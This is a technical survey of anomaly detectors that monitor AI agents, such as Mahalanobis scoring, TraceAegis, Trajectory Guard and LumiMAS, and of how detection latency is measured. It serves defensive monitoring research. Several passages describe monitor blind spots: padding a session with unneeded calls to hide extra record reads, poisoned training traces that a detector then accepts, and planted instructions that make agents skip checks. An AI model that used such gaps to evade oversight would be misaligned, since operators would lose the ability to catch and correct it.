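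The same arithmetic can test a claim about Salesforce's monitor, which compares each session with the histories of the user, the agent and the organisation. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* calls an anomaly at all three levels "statistically near-impossible by chance". *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a set of notes on the talk behind that claim, more cautiously describes three such deviations as "much harder to generate by chance".

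If each level flags 5% of normal sessions and the levels are independent, all three flag 1 normal session in 8,000. A platform with 100,000 normal sessions a day would have about 12 of these false alarms a day.

The levels aren't independent, because they all score the same session. When an accountant at a small firm exports a year of invoices, the number of records is unusual for her, for the agent and for the firm. If the three z-scores follow a bell curve and each pair has a correlation of 0.8, all three would exceed their 5% thresholds in about 1.7% of normal sessions, or 1,700 sessions a day. Neither source gives the real correlation, so the true number could be much lower. Requiring all three levels to agree still removes about two thirds of the false alarms in this example, which supports the weaker claim but not the stronger one.

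### Signals that normally move together

Correlation can also be useful. If two signals usually rise together, a session in which only one of them rises is suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance measures this. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images of industrial products, describes it as a classical tool for finding outliers in data with several variables. For two signals with correlation ρ, the squared distance is:

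*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With more signals, the formula uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of signals varies together. With two signals that each follow a bell curve, *D*² exceeds 9.21 in only 1% of normal sessions.

The support agent averages 5 tool calls and 10 records, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Suppose that calls and records have a correlation of 0.8. Three sessions then have these scores:

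| Tool calls | Records read | z-scores | *D*² if uncorrelated | *D*² with correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | (2, 2) | 8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 14 | (0, 2) | 4 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 6 | (2, −2) | 8 | 40 |

With 7 calls, the agent normally reads about 13 records, so 14 is unremarkable. With 5 calls it normally reads 10, and the standard deviation among such sessions is 1.2, so 14 records is 3.3 standard deviations too many. The third session is the most unusual, because 6 records is six standard deviations too few for 7 calls. No single z-score in the table exceeds 2, so the maximum rule would flag none of the three sessions at any reasonable threshold.

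The distance doesn't distinguish between good and bad directions. The third session may come from a customer who misspelled an order number, which caused several look-ups to fail. An attacker can also exploit the correlation. Reading 15 records scores 17.4 with 5 calls but only 6.3 with 7, so an attacker could hide the additional reading by making two unnecessary calls.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate from a short history. Fifteen signals have 105 pairwise correlations. With 20 past sessions, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.8 can easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92, and the session with 5 calls and 14 records would then score anywhere from 5.7 to 26. Shrinkage reduces this instability by pulling the estimated matrix towards a simpler one without correlations. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), a language model writes detection programs for time series.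 One of these programs gives the estimated matrix a weight of 95%. Another adds a small constant to the variances, and it can detect when the usual relationship between channels breaks down, even if each channel is within its normal range.

The threshold of 9.21 is also correct only for bell-shaped data. In *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems*, a 2026 paper on rocket engines, the critical distance was often 30% or 40% above the textbook value. Raising 9.21 by 30% gives 12.0, and the session with 5 calls and 14 records would then no longer trigger an alert. Agents' data may be closer to bell-shaped than rocket data or further from it, so it makes sense to set the threshold from the agent's own past sessions.

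Like a sum, the Mahalanobis distance dilutes single signals. With 15 independent signals, the 99% threshold rises to 30.6, and one abnormal signal must deviate by 5.5 standard deviations to cross it alone, compared with 3.4 under the maximum rule.

### Shukla's five axes

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, addresses that dilution by testing groups of signals both separately and jointly. The method, called Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), processes about 15 metrics as they arrive:

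1. It converts each metric into a rolling z-score, using the mean and standard deviation over a window of 80.
2. It merges the z-scores into five axis scores: capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, interaction with people, and economic and environmental impact.
3. It follows each axis score with an exponentially weighted moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.25. It flags the axis if the score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from that average.
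4. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of the five axis scores from their running mean, and raises a joint alert above the 99% threshold, which is 15.1 for five scores.

The paper gives no formula for the second step. The formula matters because slow responses and low throughput may be symptoms of one fault, but their z-scores have opposite signs and would cancel in a plain sum. In the third step, the algorithm updates the average before comparing the new value with it. This moves the average a quarter of the way towards the new value, so a jump of 4 standard deviations counts as 3. The third step can also miss slow drift, because the average follows it.

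Shukla simulated three kinds of office work, injected four types of anomaly, and repeated each experiment ten times. For goal drift, in which agents depart from their specification, the results were:

| Method | Detection latency | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

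These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. According to the text, the time saved over static thresholds is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all anomaly types. But the saving works out to 6.7 seconds for goal drift, based on the table, and 7.5 seconds for safety violations, based on the text's own figures of 4.2 and 11.7 seconds.

It is also unclear how AMDM can be faster and raise fewer false alarms than either of its components. If it alerts when either test fires, it should produce at least as many false alarms as each test alone. If it alerts only when both fire, it can't be faster than the slower one. The stand-alone versions must have used different settings or inputs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

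The false-positive rate of 0.9% is also hard to interpret without the recall at the same threshold, which Shukla doesn't report. At 95% recall, AMDM's false-positive rate is 7.5%, still lower than the 18.6% for static thresholds. But if the 7.5% rate carried over to the support agent's 980 normal sessions, there would be 74 false alarms instead of 9.

Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a workplace assistant over two weeks, in which two people labelled the anomalies. The paper reports how well they agreed but gives no separate detection results for this log, so it isn't clear what the log contributes. The remaining evidence is a simulation in which one person designed the detector, the normal behaviour and the anomalies. The design is sensible, and testing axes separately and jointly is worth copying, but the claim that it halves detection latency needs an independent test.

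### Letting a classifier choose the weights

If an operator has examples of past deviations, a classifier can learn how to combine the signals. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, is a weighted sum with learnt weights, converted into a probability:

P(deviation) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ))

More flexible classifiers, such as ensembles of decision trees, can also learn that a signal matters only in combination with another.

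Canale trained a model on the outputs of existing detectors, an approach called stacking. With at most ten false positives a day, the model found 59% of the attacks in new simulated worlds, while the best hand-set rule found 45%. The model did equally well when its training data left out ten of the attack types. A naive Bayes classifier found only 37%, possibly because it adds up the evidence from each signal as though the signals were independent.

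Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, computed 16 features per trace and used them to classify traces from two multi-agent systems, one for stock-market analysis and one for research and writing. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, classified 98.0% of the stock-market traces and 94.8% of the research and writing traces correctly. Support vector data description (SVDD), which learns a boundary around normal traces without examples of failures, classified 96.5% and 89.6% correctly.

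The researchers labelled every trace in which an agent or tool ran more than once as an anomaly. The features include the number of tool calls and steps, so the classifiers could partly rediscover the labelling rule. Most of the traces were also anomalous, which makes accuracy look better than it would in normal use. The paper's figures imply that the writing test set had 49 normal traces, of which XGBoost flagged 6 and SVDD flagged 12. A false-positive rate of 24%, as with SVDD, would mean 240 false alarms in the support agent's 980 normal sessions. (The stock-market class counts add up to 4,725 traces, although the paper gives the total as 4,275. The test results fit the larger number.)

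Both detectors missed the same 13 stock-market anomalies. These were typically short traces in which the agents took a wrong path without repeating themselves or causing an error, so every feature stayed within its normal range. Combining the features differently can't catch these anomalies, because none of the features shows anything unusual. Detectors that learn from sequences of actions may do better.

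The other obstacle is a shortage of labelled failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that supervised detectors need them both to train models and to choose between them. An operator with three known incidents has too few for either. A hand-set rule that gives common signals less weight seems better until reviewers have labelled a reasonable number of alerts.

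### From scores to severity bands

Operators often convert scores into severity bands so that reviewers know which alert to open first. SecureAuth's *Anomalies*, the documentation for a commercial monitor of AI users and agents, describes one such scheme. The monitor scores each signal separately instead of combining them. Each detector computes a robust score by comparing one signal, such as hourly tool calls, with the user's or agent's own median and median absolute deviation. Most of these detectors fire only on increases, with thresholds between 3.5 and 5. An alert starts as low severity and becomes medium at a score of 8, high at 20 and critical at 40.

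The alert then moves up one band if the value is the most extreme among at least 20 peers in the organisation, and down one band if the value is below the user's or agent's own past maximum.

The support agent in the earlier example read 400 records in one of its last ten sessions. A new session with 40 records has a robust score of about 20, which is rated high. If the session is also the most extreme among 20 peers, its rating rises to critical, but the earlier 400-record session brings it back down to high. Lowering the rating is reasonable if the 400 records were a group booking, but if they were an unnoticed attack, that attack makes a second one look less serious.

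SecureAuth gives no evidence for the cut-offs of 8, 20 and 40. If the data followed a bell curve, even a score of 8 would almost never occur by chance, so the bands make sense only for data with long tails. The right cut-offs depend on how long those tails are. For calls that a policy has already blocked, SecureAuth uses plain counts instead, rating 10 blocked calls in an hour as medium and 25 as high.

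Keeping the detectors separate makes each alert easy to understand, but it doesn't combine weak evidence from different signals. Three independent signals with z-scores of 3 would not trigger separate detectors that fire at 3.5, but together they give a squared Mahalanobis distance of 27, far above the 99% threshold of 11.3.

A compound score's bands should not be read as probabilities. Canale found that the score with discounts for common signals ranked alerts well but was poorly calibrated, so a risk of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of an attack.

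### Showing which signal drove the score

A reviewer who sees only "risk 0.83" has to search the whole trace for the cause. The monitor can narrow that search by listing each signal's contribution, which is *w* × *z* in a weighted sum and −2 ln *p* in Fisher's method. Under the maximum rule, the whole score comes from one signal.

The Mahalanobis distance is harder to explain, because the anomaly may lie in the relationship between two signals. For the session with 5 calls and 14 records, the standard breakdown attributes the entire score of 11.1 to the records, although the records alone would have scored only 4. The rest comes from the mismatch between the records and the calls. A more useful message would be "14 records read; sessions with 5 calls usually read about 10". Shukla reports that the capability and robustness axes contributed most to the score during goal drift, but does not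 include the plot that would show this.

Pathak and colleagues applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to classifiers. The numbers of tools, steps and agents ranked highest for both XGBoost and SVDD. This check can also expose a flawed detector, since a model that relies mainly on step counts will probably miss a short session that goes wrong.

Some operators choose a simpler score to make alerts easier to explain. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Salesforce's team gave up possible gains in accuracy for a distance-based score that a language model could explain to investigators in plain English. SecureAuth's alerts start with a written reason, the observed value, the usual value and their ratio. The robust score and z-score are in an expandable section. When policies block an agent's calls to many different tools, the alert lists up to 50 of them so that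 the reviewer can tell whether the agent is probing for access or doing a legitimate task that the policy forbids.

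## Can a detector judge the order and meaning of an agent's actions?

Compound scores built from session totals miss refunds to the wrong customer and correct steps taken in the wrong order. A detector has to score the sequence of steps, their content, or both to catch such deviations.

### Counting which tool follows which

The simplest sequence score is based on how often one action has followed another. Suppose the support agent has ten tools, and its past traces contain 1,000 customer look-ups. Immediately after a look-up, it sent a reply 600 times, checked an order 350 times, saved a file 50 times and never emailed an outside address. The estimated probability of saving a file next is therefore 5%. If the monitor scores each step as −ln *p*, where *p* is the step's estimated probability, saving a file scores 3.0.

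An outside email would have a probability of 0 and an infinite score, although 1,000 look-ups can't prove that the agent never has a good reason to send one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which uses these counts to estimate how reliably agents finish their tasks, solves this by adding a small constant to every count, a method called smoothing. Adding 1 to each of the ten counts gives the email a probability of 1/1,010 and a score of 6.9.

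A score like this is based only on the current step and the one before it. If the agent sometimes saves a file after a look-up and often emails saved invoices, then looking up a customer, saving a file and emailing it outside consists of two ordinary transitions, even if the agent has never done all three in a row. Using the previous two steps would catch this, but it takes far more data. With ten tools, a model has 90 free transition probabilities if it uses one previous step and 900 if it uses two.

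*Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between a shorter and a longer memory using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Here the longer memory is preferred only if it improves the log-likelihood of the traces by more than 810. But the criterion measures how well a model predicts typical runs, so it could favour the shorter memory even when an attack is visible only with the longer one.

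### Rules learnt from normal runs

TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues' system for monitoring a clinic's triage agent, learns rules instead of probabilities. It first sorts the tools into levels based on the order of calls in normal traces. In the clinic, the tool that extracts symptoms is on level 1, the tool that analyses them is on level 2, and the departments' tools are on level 3. The agent can call tools on the same level in any order, such as orthopaedics before psychiatry or the reverse.

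The system then splits each trace into short units that follow the levels. A visit to two departments becomes two units, each running from the symptoms to one department. A language model summarises units of the same type into a rule with conditions, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace passes only if its units have appeared before and their conditions hold.

Liu and colleagues built a clinic agent and a procurement agent and generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence that didn't fit the task. The researchers tested several language models with and without TraceAegis. The published results for the clinic imply these rates:

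| Language model | Recall alone | Recall with TraceAegis | False-positive rate alone | False-positive rate with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 94% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 93% | 52% | 36% |

Recall improved with every model, but the false-positive rate still depended heavily on which model the operator used. Procurement was harder, with 93% recall and a 7% false-positive rate using DeepSeek-V3.

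The levels matter more than the conditions. Removing the levels lowered accuracy in the clinic from 95% to 42% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 97% to 71% with DeepSeek-V3, while removing the conditions lowered it only to 89% and 91%. Without levels, the language model had to summarise long, tangled traces. In one example, it merged visits to three departments into a single rule and left out one department.

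Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a vulnerability-detection agent that a technology company used in production. The company's security testers planted 140 anomalies in the agent's sequence of actions, and TraceAegis caught 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. This test is better evidence than the generated traces, but the attacks were staged, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for it.

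TraceAegis never discards a relationship between tools once it has learnt it. If the training traces contain an unnoticed attack, TraceAegis will therefore accept that attack's order of calls until the operator rebuilds the rules from clean data.

### Why averaging hides a bad step

Rules about tool order work less well for agents that solve each task differently. Many detectors instead convert each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

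The easiest way to compare traces of different lengths is to average the embeddings of their steps. But if one step in a ten-step trace is wrong, it contributes only a tenth of the average. Reordering the steps also doesn't change the average, so this method can't detect steps taken in the wrong order.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, measured how badly this works. The test set contained 1,000 normal traces and 836 traces into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. Advani reports F1, which combines precision and recall:

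F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector using averaged embeddings, a variational autoencoder, had an F1 of 0.69 and missed 43% of the anomalies. A one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53. Flagging every trace in this test set would give an F1 of 0.63, so the autoencoder scored only slightly better than that and the other two scored worse.

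### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. If an operator trains it only on normal traces, it should rebuild normal traces well and abnormal ones badly. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

*AegisUI* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated user interfaces in AI agent systems, shows how to set the threshold without any examples of faults. Its autoencoder compresses 18 features into 8 numbers. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on normal training data, so 5% of that data exceeds it. New normal data may exceed it more often, because the network was not trained on it. A version that compressed the features into only 4 numbers reconstructed normal data so badly that the threshold became useless.

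Reconstruction error, like a z-score, doesn't distinguish unusual behaviour from wrong behaviour. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that rare but valid traces also produce high errors.

### Trajectory Guard's two-part loss

Advani's solution scores the steps in order and checks them against the task. One part of the network converts the task into 128 numbers. Another part, a recurrent network, reads the steps one at a time and updates a running summary of 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild the steps from that summary.

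Training minimises the sum of two losses:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The contrastive loss trains the network to recognise which steps belong to which task. In its standard form, it is max(0, *d*(task, own steps) − *d*(task, other steps) + 1), where *d* is a distance and the "other steps" come from a different task in the same training batch. It falls to 0 once a task is closer to its own steps than to the others by at least 1. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt steps, and it trains the network to recognise coherent sequences. The network should then identify a normal-looking refund in answer to a question about opening hours as a mismatch with the task, and a jumbled sequence as incoherent.

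On a validation set, combining the contrastive and reconstruction losses gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction loss alone.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal traces from two public datasets, Galileo and AgentAlign. Its test F1 was 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. The published precision and recall imply false-positive rates of about 10% and 4%. At those rates, the network would raise roughly 40 to 95 false alarms in 980 normal sessions of the support agent.

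The main advantage over a judge model is speed:

| Detector | F1, both datasets | Inference time per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard, on a graphics processor | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Trajectory Guard, on an ordinary processor | 0.92 | 161 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-exp, by API | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, by API | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini, by API | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Phi-3-mini, on a faster graphics processor | 0.81 | 892 ms |

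On a GPU, Trajectory Guard is 17 times faster than the fastest judge, but on a CPU it is only 3.5 times faster. It is no more accurate than GPT-4o mini and slightly less accurate than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The test anomalies are also probably easier to detect than real ones. GPT-5 made them by inserting steps into normal traces, such as searching for new apps to download while changing a customer's phone plan. The abnormal traces are therefore longer than the normal ones they came from, so a detector could improve its score just by using length. None of Advani's baselines uses length alone. Advani acknowledges that relying on faults written by GPT-5 risks circularity.

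To address this, Advani also tested the detector on two external sets. It caught 86% of 3,802 abnormal traces from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal traces, so the tests can't measure the false-positive rate. The traces also came from different agents than the training data, so the detector may have flagged some of them because they were unfamiliar. Abbasi and colleagues' combined detector flagged at least half of the harmless sessions in unfamiliar domains. Running Advani's detector on successful traces from the same sources as the external sets would show whether it also flags harmless behaviour.

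The detector's F1 also falls with trace length, from 0.96 for traces of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for those with 11 or more. The summary has 128 numbers regardless of trace length, so long traces lose detail and valid ones look abnormal. The coding agent averages 100 tool calls per session, far beyond the lengths at which the detector does best.

### Joining numbers and text

Trajectory Guard's embeddings leave out signals such as running time and token counts. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines such signals with embeddings to monitor groups of cooperating agents. One autoencoder processes numerical features of each agent's work, and another processes embeddings of the language model's outputs. Both process the steps in order. A third autoencoder takes their compressed summaries and learns which combinations are normal.

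The researchers ran more than 2,000 normal sessions of each of seven applications. The test set for each had 100 normal and 100 abnormal sessions. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge. Each cell shows recall, then the false-positive rate:

| Failure | Numbers only | Text only | Combined | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64%, 13% | 63%, 20% | 65%, 12% | 21%, 6% |
| Bias | 63%, 46% | 67%, 44% | 65%, 33% | 93%, 11% |
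| Malicious instructions in the user's message | 83%, 40% | 87%, 23% | 84%, 24% | 90%, 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 97%, 9% | 91%, 9% | 94%, 6% | 97%, 87% |
| False information in the agents' database | 80%, 75% | 71%, 28% | 61%, 65% | 89%, 30% |

The web-page attack was the easiest for the autoencoders to detect because it lured agents into following one link after another, which changed the number and order of steps as well as the text. LogBERT, an older detector that learns sequences of log events, did equally well on this attack, with 97% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. But its average accuracy over all the failures was only 63%, compared with 75% for the combined detector.

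Combining text and numerical features doesn't always help. When attackers put false information in the database, the text detector classified 72% of sessions correctly, but the combined detector classified only 48% correctly, slightly worse than chance. The numerical features were almost uninformative here, and adding them seems to have obscured the useful information in the text.

The combined detector took an average of 0.057 seconds per session, while the judge took 8.4 seconds. The gap was bigger than in Advani's tests, partly because the judge examined each agent's input and output. But the combined detector's average false-positive rate was 27%, which would mean about 260 false alarms in the support agent's 980 normal sessions. A language model that reviewed the alerts cut this rate by about 60%, but this required a slow model call for each flagged session.

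Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool usually requires retraining the detector, while rewording a task without changing its meaning usually doesn't. Training takes a little over an hour on an ordinary processor, so the main burden is collecting new sessions of normal behaviour.

### Finding the faulty step

A reviewer also needs to know where the session went wrong, but only three of the nine anomaly-detection studies in Wang and colleagues' survey trace the anomaly to a particular part of the session.

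In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to judge the order and meaning of an agent's actions. The model reads a trace and outputs whether it contains an error and, if so, the number of the first faulty step. They suggest running it every few steps so the agent can return to the point before the error and try again. This would work for a file edit, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

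Training requires traces with known errors. The researchers took successful traces, changed one step in each, and had a language model write the rest of the session as though the error had happened. They introduced three kinds of fault: failed tasks, wasted steps, and agents that carry on when the task is impossible or already finished. The dataset has 63,484 traces, half of them normal. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with 94.5% of the labels for the faulty step.

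TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. If these figures refer to the abnormal class, about 17% of normal traces raised an alert. It located the faulty step in 53.8% of cases, compared with less than 10% for four untrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers left one domain out of training, detection in that domain barely worsened, but TrajAD located only 38.3% of the faulty steps there, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on that domain.

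A correct answer had to give the right step number and roughly the right description of the error. The description was required because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. The guesses may have worked because most of the errors were placed in the middle of traces.

That choice probably also makes the test easier than real use. *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed coding agents, located 54% to 57% of the decisive errors in the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start may follow its wrong plan consistently, so there is no later turning point to find.

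Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose language models fail to locate errors regardless of their size, but they tested only small models. *TripletAD* (2026) cites results in which leading language models without special training found the faulty step in up to 73.9% of text traces. These results aren't directly comparable, because they come from a different benchmark where each trace is already known to contain an error, but they make it hard to accept that general-purpose models fail at any size.

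### Comparing requests with examples

Over a long session, an agent can gradually forget instructions such as "always run the tests before you say you're finished", which is called "persona drift". In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026) tries to detect this in coding agents by comparing embeddings of the user's messages with those of short example sentences that describe either good habits (positive examples) or known mistakes (negative examples). The score is the average similarity to the three closest positive examples minus the average similarity to the three closest negative ones, with weights that user feedback can adjust. A score below −0.032 triggers a warning, as does a close match with any single negative example.

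The system examines what the user types instead of what the agent does, so it is closer to a detector of risky requests than of drift. If a user makes an ordinary request and the agent skips the tests, the score doesn't change.

The thresholds come from only 100 synthetic messages, half good and half bad. Wang measures performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Rewriting abstract maxims as concrete sentences about tasks raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. It rose to 0.92 after Wang added ten negative examples based on test messages the system had misclassified, so the last figure is not a fair measure of performance.

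The paper's abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on separate messages from real sessions, but the section describing that test lists the results as still to come. Until they appear, the 0.83 is hard to rely on.

Wang also tested whether the warnings change how models behave. Across six language models, each given 20 risky requests, adding the warning raised the average safety score from 0.83 to 0.84, which could easily be chance. Only one of four kinds of behaviour improved significantly, with the models becoming less likely to go along with invented past agreements. With four tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one such result is up to 19% even if the warnings do nothing.

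### What each detector needs

| Detector | Data for training | Faults needed | Content it reads | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 normal traces | Synthetic ones, to set the threshold | Task and steps | 32 ms or 161 ms |
| TraceAegis | Normal traces from each agent | None for learning the rules | Tool inputs and outputs | Not reported |
| TrajAD | About 57,000 traces, half of them faulty | Yes, with the faulty step marked | Whole trace, including reasoning | Not reported |
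| LumiMAS | About 2,000 normal sessions per application | 100 per application, to set the threshold | Language model outputs; none for the numerical part | 57 ms on average |
| Nautilus Compass | Hand-written example sentences | 50 synthetic messages, to set the threshold | User's messages | 164 ms, or 1.8 s with its other functions |

A detector trained on normal data may still need known faults to set its threshold. Trajectory Guard and LumiMAS choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on a validation set with known faults. Half of LumiMAS's validation sessions are abnormal, and a threshold tuned for that mix will usually be too low when only 2% of sessions contain a deviation. An operator with no known faults could instead set the threshold at a percentile of the detector's errors on normal data, as AegisUI does, but would then have no estimate of recall.

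Labels may not improve accuracy much, though. Pathak and colleagues found only a modest gain in their tests, and they point out that data for a detector trained only on normal traces is easier to prepare.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes TraceAegis as needing labelled templates for each scenario, but Liu and colleagues say it extracts its rules automatically from normal traces. Somebody still has to confirm that those traces are normal, and repeat the process for each agent.

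Lack of access to content can be a bigger obstacle than lack of labels. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's prompts, but the tool inputs it reads include patients' symptoms. A company that can't let its monitor see such data has to rely on tool names and numerical features, and would miss most deviations visible only in the text. Some detectors need even more access. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* notes that MindGuard, which detects manipulated tools, reads the language model's internal attention weights. An operator using a model through an API normally can't obtain these.

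### Staged faults and real failures

Nearly all of these results come from tests on faults that researchers created. The main exception is Trajectory Guard's test on the 184 Who&When logs, which record real failures but include no successful runs for comparison. The hallucinations and biased answers in LumiMAS are also real model errors, although the researchers designed the applications to provoke them. LumiMAS's combined detector caught about 65% of each, making them among its harder cases.

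Real failures can be harder to see than inserted steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that an omission hardly changes the shape of a run, because the remaining text and tool use look ordinary. If the support agent changes the address on an account without checking that the customer owns it, the run contains no strange step to reveal the mistake. The paper's detector compares each step with a reference built from successful runs.

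Training on synthetic traces can also cause false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a classifier trained on 35,000 synthetic traces that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Better test material is starting to appear. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces 486 failed runs from realistic coding and tool-use tasks, in which people marked the errors. Because every run failed, the dataset can be used to test whether a detector finds the faulty step, but not how often it raises false alarms.

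### Outdated judges

Newer models have replaced most of the language models used for comparison, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Trajectory Guard only roughly matched the better judges of its time, so a current judge might well be more accurate than it. TraceAegis's advantage over a language model alone may also have shrunk, although TraceAegis would benefit from a better model too.

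A newer judge won't necessarily solve the problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites an experiment on agents that fail but appear to have succeeded. Across five judges and five prompting strategies, no combination exceeded an AUC of 0.65.

The small detectors' speed advantage is more likely to last, since they do far less computation. But inference time is only one part of detection latency. If a monitor scores only finished sessions, replacing an 8-second judge with a 57-millisecond detector raises the alert about 8 seconds sooner, which is still too late to prevent any harm the agent did during the session.

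## How is detection latency measured, and how is a target set?

Suppose the support agent obeys a planted instruction at 10:00 and starts exporting customer records. The first logs of the export reach the monitor at 10:03, and the monitor raises an alert at 10:11. A reviewer confirms at 10:15 that the export is an attack, and by 10:20 the operator has revoked the agent's access. Detection latency, the time from onset to alert, is 11 minutes. But people describing this incident could give very different figures without saying anything false:

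| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector receives its input | Detector returns a score | Under a second |
| Logs arrive | Alert | 8 minutes |
| Alert | Access revoked | 9 minutes |
| Onset | Alert | 11 minutes |
| Onset | Reviewer confirms | 15 minutes |
| Onset | Access revoked | 20 minutes |

A vendor could report the first row and a security team the last, even if both use the same product. NHIMG's *How should security teams measure detection latency for AI agent incidents?*, a guide from a site about machine identities, recommends recording a timestamp at every stage, calculating each delay separately, and keeping fully automated responses apart from those that wait for staff. The guide includes no measurements, but its advice takes little effort to follow and shows which stages take longest. NHIMG warns that when logs are scattered across several systems, matching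 them up can take longer than anything else.

### Inference time is a small part of the delay

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that scores each agent step in about 200 microseconds, after a median of 674 microseconds to prepare the signals. In the example traces, alerts for injected faults came one step after onset. A step usually includes a call to a language model, which takes far longer than a millisecond, so nearly all of the delay was the wait for the agent's next suspicious action.

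Some detectors need several such steps. Dubey's monitor predicts the agent's next step and adds up the prediction errors over time. When a failure continued for at least nine steps after onset, the monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than a simpler detector's, which used the Mahalanobis distance. The advantage was only 9 points when three steps or fewer remained. On a benchmark from another research group, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of onset, and the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Most of these runs ended before the evidence could build up, so a faster processor wouldn't have helped.

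### When does a deviation begin?

Onset is easiest to mark when researchers cause the deviation themselves. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write pairs of coding sessions with the same task. One session in each pair completes the task faithfully, and the other turns harmful at a labelled step. Annotators agreed on that step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

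Even in a staged attack, evaluators have to choose when to start measuring latency. If a malicious instruction arrives at step 3 and the agent first obeys it at step 5, measuring from step 3 includes two steps in which the agent did nothing wrong.

Natural failures are harder to label. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models looked for the root cause in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 766 runs, two of the three agreed in another 346, and people settled the remaining 384. Some of this disagreement may arise because "root cause" can refer to more than one step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to failure, from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure. When the origin comes before the decisive step, latency measured from the origin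 is longer. Annotators also need hindsight because, according to *AgentForesight* (2026), decisive errors often look like recoverable ones until their effects spread.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points, rather than one, in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never got back on track, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the first point by step 7, the second by about step 12 and the third by about step 16. In a run with these timings, an alert at step 14 would come seven steps after the error and two steps too late to save the run, but two steps before the first visible sign of trouble.

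For slow drift, latency depends on how onset is defined. For the support agent that reads half a record more each day, a fixed baseline might raise an alert on day 16, when the z-score reaches 4. The latency is then 15 days if onset is the first day of the increase, 8 days if it is the day the z-score reaches 2, and zero if it is the day the z-score reaches 4.

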